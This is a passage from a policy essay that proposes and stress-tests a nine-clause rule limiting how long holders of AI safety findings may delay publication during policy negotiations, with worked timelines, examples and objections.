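Several of these limits could be combined into one rule for AI findings. The holder of a finding would tell the authorities and affected parties at once. The holder could delay publication during policy negotiations, but only for a fixed time and for a reason that someone other than the holder had accepted. Published proposals for AI already cover much of the duty to tell authorities and affected parties, but they offer less guidance on when to tell the public.

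### What existing proposals provide on timing

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by O'Brien and colleagues, adapts the way security researchers report software flaws. A finder, such as a developer or an outside evaluator, reports a dangerous capability to a coordinator, ideally an office in the US government. The coordinator passes the report to the agencies and companies that can defend against the capability, to give them as much time as possible before the public finds out.

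O'Brien and colleagues want developers to have a deadline for that first report. They cite as precedents a 2022 law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyber incident, and guidelines that give federal agencies one hour. They tie secrecy to conditions rather than dates, arguing that it helps only while hostile actors don't know the capability is available or can't get a model that has it.

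One of their scenarios resembles the water-plant example. A developer discovers that an unreleased model can attack critical infrastructure by itself. The developer and federal agencies use the model to find and repair flaws, and when an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have almost no effect. The scenario doesn't specify when the public hears about this. A utility whose software no agency had checked would presumably want to know well before the year ended.

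In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that lets someone who discovers a flaw in an AI system send one report to many developers, agencies and incident databases. Their work builds on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others and adopts its deliberately broad definition of a flaw. Of the 12 existing reporting systems they surveyed, nine allow public disclosure and eight share reports with other organisations. The tool speeds up notification but sets no date for publication. *FLARE-AI* leaves policymakers to decide how disclosure timelines should balance researchers' incentives against the prevention of harm.

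The most detailed proposal on publication comes from Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They recommend that evaluators who work inside a developer's offices publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would first get a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, though the paper doesn't specify how many days. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

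Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause, which would let the developer block the findings if the public still learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause might persuade more companies to take part, but it would also let them suppress bad results, and the final recommendations leave it out.

These proposals allow waiting on grounds of repairs, security or accuracy. A holder who wants to wait for a negotiation would need a separate rule, which would have to distinguish notification from publication. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, similarly warns that people often conflate information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and that a mechanism designed on that basis may suit none of them.

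### The rule, clause by clause

The rule below is only an illustration. It covers delaying publication to allow time for policy talks. If the holder of a finding also needs time for a repair or redaction, that time runs alongside the delay and does not extend it.

1. *Within 72 hours of confirming a finding, the holder tells the authorities, every affected party it can identify and all the delegations, and gets a named person at each to acknowledge the message.* The deadline is the one in the 2022 law. The acknowledgement matters because a message can arrive without reaching anyone who is able to act on it. All the delegations must know because an agreement that one side signs in ignorance is unlikely to last. If the holder can't safely give the full finding to a rival government, it should redact the dangerous details and publish the rest.
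2. *The holder names the talks and shows how publication would probably harm them.* A general worry about diplomatic sensitivity would cover almost any finding. The harm also has to be one that ends with the talks, since waiting cannot cure any other kind.
3. *Only the part of the finding that would cause this harm may wait.* A long report may contain one result that bears on a disputed term and 20 that don't.
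4. *Nothing may wait if people outside the talks could use it to protect themselves.* Notification alone won't reach all of them. This clause applies even if publication would wreck the talks, because the people at risk never agreed to bear the cost of saving them.
5. *Someone with no stake in the talks decides within seven days of confirmation, and no answer means no delay.* That rules out most developers, and any government body that answers to one of the parties. A retired judge or a small panel would be better placed.
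6. *On the day of the decision, the holder publishes a deferral notice.* The notice gives the general subject, the publication date and the name of the developer, if the finding concerns a particular one. Without it, outsiders could not tell deferral from suppression.
7. *The delay lasts at most 30 days from confirmation, and the decider may renew it once, for up to 30 more.* Counting from confirmation means that a holder who applies late uses up its own time. The first limit is much shorter than the 90 days that, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), software researchers often allow for a repair. A vendor needs its 90 days to write and test new code, whereas negotiators who already have the finding need only decide how to respond. If an outside evaluator made the finding, it keeps a finished report and may publish on the last day without the developer's consent.
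8. *The delay ends at once if the finding leaks, the developer deploys the model, the danger causes harm or the talks finish.* After a leak, silence protects nothing and leaves the public with the leaker's version. Once the model is on sale, its users and anyone they might attack face the danger directly. Harm shows that the decider underestimated the cost of waiting.
9. *When the finding comes out, the decider publishes the reasons for the delay.* The holder is the wrong author. As Hoefer points out about incident reports, a candid account of what a company knew, and when, is also useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. A company writing its own reasons would therefore be tempted to keep them vague.

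The evaluator's right to publish, in the seventh clause, may be the hardest term to get into a contract, but it has a precedent. METR received nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on risks at several companies, and Charnock and colleagues note that METR did not need their approval to publish it.

### A finding confirmed on 1 October

Suppose an evaluator confirms a finding on 1 October, and the talks it might affect open on 10 November.

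| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 October | The evaluator confirms the finding, and the 30 days begin |
| 4 October | Last day to notify the authorities, affected parties and delegations |
| 8 October | Last day for the decision; if the decider allows a delay, the deferral notice comes out the same day |
| 31 October | The first delay ends, and the evaluator publishes unless the decider has renewed it |
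| 10 November | The talks open |
| 30 November | The renewed delay ends, and the evaluator publishes whether or not the talks have finished |

The first delay runs out ten days before the talks begin, so it protects only the preparations. To withhold the finding during the talks, the holder has to persuade the decider again at the end of October. By then it should be clearer whether the talks will take place and which terms are in dispute. If the decider renews the delay for the full 30 days, the delegations have 20 days of talks before the finding comes out. If they finish on 18 November, the finding comes out that day, and if they are still talking in December, it will already be public.

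An evaluator who had confirmed the finding on 1 September would have had to publish by 31 October, even with a renewal. The finding would have been public before the talks opened, so there would have been little point in asking for a delay. The rule cannot delay publication until talks that are more than 60 days away. That seems right, because publishing two months ahead gives the delegations time to consider the finding and everyone else time to comment.

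This gives developers a reason to confirm findings late. A developer that suspects a problem in September could put off the decisive test until 5 November, and the first 30 days would then last until 5 December. Evaluators with continuous access to the developer might notice that it had stopped testing. Quarterly reports would also help, because the evaluators could use them to describe a suspicion the developer had left unresolved.

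### Two delays that would fail

The reported halt to CAISI's assessments does not meet the requirement to name the talks. President Trump had already signed the executive order, and carrying out an order is not a negotiation. On a generous reading, the talks could be the White House's discussions with developers about voluntary testing standards, which were under way by July. But officials reportedly stopped the assessments as a group, so nobody could have shown that each one would harm those discussions.

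The choice of who decided also fails the rule. Sean Cairncross, one of the officials who reportedly told CAISI to stop, had pushed for security to play a larger part in model evaluation, and the Hindustan Times account describes the order as a victory for him. There was also no deferral notice or end date. If CAISI had confirmed a finding on 9 June, about when the halt became public, the rule would have required publication by 8 August at the latest, or by 3 August if the discussions ended that day, when the White House announced that its framework was final.

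The government's better argument is that the assessments could help an adversary. That is a reason to redact them, and this rule does not make that reason stronger or weaker.

OpenAI's handling of the Medicare portal fails the first clause. The company took a month to tell the Australian government, about ten times the 72 hours allowed. Its email to a general public inbox would not have counted as notification until somebody acknowledged it.

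Even if OpenAI had given prompt notice, the rule would not have allowed it to delay publication. The company named no policy negotiations, and owners of similar websites could have used the news to check their own systems. An unfinished investigation could justify leaving uncertain details out of the first public account.

### A delay the rule would allow

The water-plant finding would not qualify either, because utilities with unrepaired software could act on it. When the company published the flaw, it could not hold back the fact that an AI model had exploited it unaided, because a utility deciding how urgently to act would want to know that attackers may soon need no expertise.

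A finding about how to verify an agreement has a better chance of qualifying for deferral. Suppose two governments plan to limit the largest AI training runs and to verify the limit by counting the chips in big data centres. On 1 October an evaluator confirms that a developer could hide a forbidden run by spreading it over many small sites. Both delegations have the full result by 4 October. Nobody else needs it for protection, because there is no agreement to break yet.

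The evaluator argues that immediate publication would force each government to defend or reject chip counting in public before its experts had checked the result. The Soviet delegation's refusal to discuss American seismic data in 1959 makes this fear reasonable, though a private approach might well have failed then too. The decider accepts the argument for the result about small sites. The same report tests how accurately inspectors can count chips at one large site. That part would not unsettle the talks, so the evaluator publishes it on time.

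On 8 October the evaluator announces that it has a further finding about verifying training limits and will publish it by 31 October. By then experts from both sides have repeated the test and are working on a second check, based on electricity use, to put before the delegations on 10 November. The decider renews the delay. If the delegations agree on the second check on 21 November and close the talks, the evaluator publishes that day. If they are still arguing on 30 November, it publishes anyway. In either case, it may leave out the exact steps for hiding a training run.

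This delay exposes nobody to danger, and the people drafting the agreement know everything the evaluator knows. The gain is uncertain, because the experts might have worked just as well if the finding had been public. Legislators and the public also lose up to 60 days in which they could have pressed for a better method. If the agreement would bind the two countries without a later vote, the decider should end the delay some days before the signing so that outsiders can object.

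### Objections from both sides

Defenders of delay may object that the deferral notice reveals too much. If the rule allows a delay only when a finding would harm talks, any notice reveals that such a finding exists, and the posturing may begin at once. Leaving out the developer's name would help only a little. O'Brien and colleagues expect most early reports of dangerous capabilities to come from five to ten companies, so journalists would have few to check.

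Anonymous notices would also be unfair to the other companies. In the earlier example of 100 models, deferring 14 dangerous results left readers with a 45% suspicion that each of the 44 models without a report was dangerous. Anonymous notices would leave that figure unchanged, while notices naming the 14 models would return it to 20% for the other 30. Naming the developer is better, even though many readers will assume the worst about it. If merely knowing that a finding exists would ruin the talks, this rule can't protect them. Only a secret delay could, and nobody outside could check it.

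The parties could not keep the finding quiet past 30 November by prolonging the talks, which opponents of delay will expect them to try. The limit applies to the finding and not to the talks, so a second round or a renamed meeting would not restart the count. A delegation that wants publication might instead stall, hoping that public anger will weaken the other side. In the October example it would have to stall for 20 days, which is not long in diplomacy, but the other side also knows the date and can prepare for it.

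#### Who could be trusted to decide

The decider is probably the weakest part of the rule. O'Brien and colleagues wanted an impartial coordinator and suggested several places to put it, including the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. They thought companies might worry less about reporting there because its parent agency, NIST, is not a regulator. By November 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

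Some protections for evaluators would also suit a decider. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between assignments, making them disclose conflicts of interest, and requiring a gap before they work for a company they have assessed or for its competitors. They advise against excluding everyone who has ever had ties to a developer, because few people have the expertise. A decider needs less technical knowledge than an evaluator, so there should be more candidates to choose from.

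A panel that must be unanimous to allow a delay would be harder to capture than one person. If each of three members had an independent 30% chance of giving in to pressure, all three would give in about 3% of the time. If one government had appointed all three, the chances would not be independent, and the figure could be close to 30%. Each side in the talks could choose one member and those two could choose the third, as parties to commercial arbitration often do, but then two of the three would have been chosen by somebody with a stake. Limiting the panel's power is a better protection. A captured panel could delay a finding by 60 days but could not suppress it, provided that the evaluator really is free to publish at the end.

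#### Dates that fall badly and rivals who publish first

A fixed date may also fall at the worst moment. Suppose the delegations in the October example plan to sign on 2 December. The finding would come out two days earlier, when public attention was highest and there was no time to redraft. A grace period like Project Zero's would be risky here, because a signing can be postponed repeatedly and there would be a new request for delay each time.

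The delegations will have known the last possible publication date since the decider renewed the delay, so they can move the signing or prepare an explanation. The evaluator can also publish early, perhaps on 20 November, if both sides prefer that. Publication could still fall too close to the signing, and defenders of delay have to accept that some agreements may suffer as a result. But publishing on a date everyone knows should do less damage than a leak on the eve of the signing.

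Even if one evaluator delays publishing a finding, another may publish it first. Britain's AI Security Institute tests many of the same models as its American counterpart. Affected parties can also go public. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility, as Arnold and Llerena recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). If three other teams each had a 10% chance per month of reaching and publishing the same result, the chance of at least one doing so within two months would be about 47%.

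Opponents of delay can fairly conclude that many deferrals would achieve nothing, especially for models already on sale, which anybody can test. Before allowing a delay, the decider should ask who else is likely to have the finding. This would be easier if reporting systems collected the information. Organisations that receive flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that they badly need to know whether a reporter has gone public or is about to, but only two of the 12 systems collect this, Google's and the one run by the security coordinator CERT. If someone else publishes first, the delay ends that day. A holder with a finished report can then correct mistakes in the other account within hours, which is another reason to complete the report before asking for a delay.
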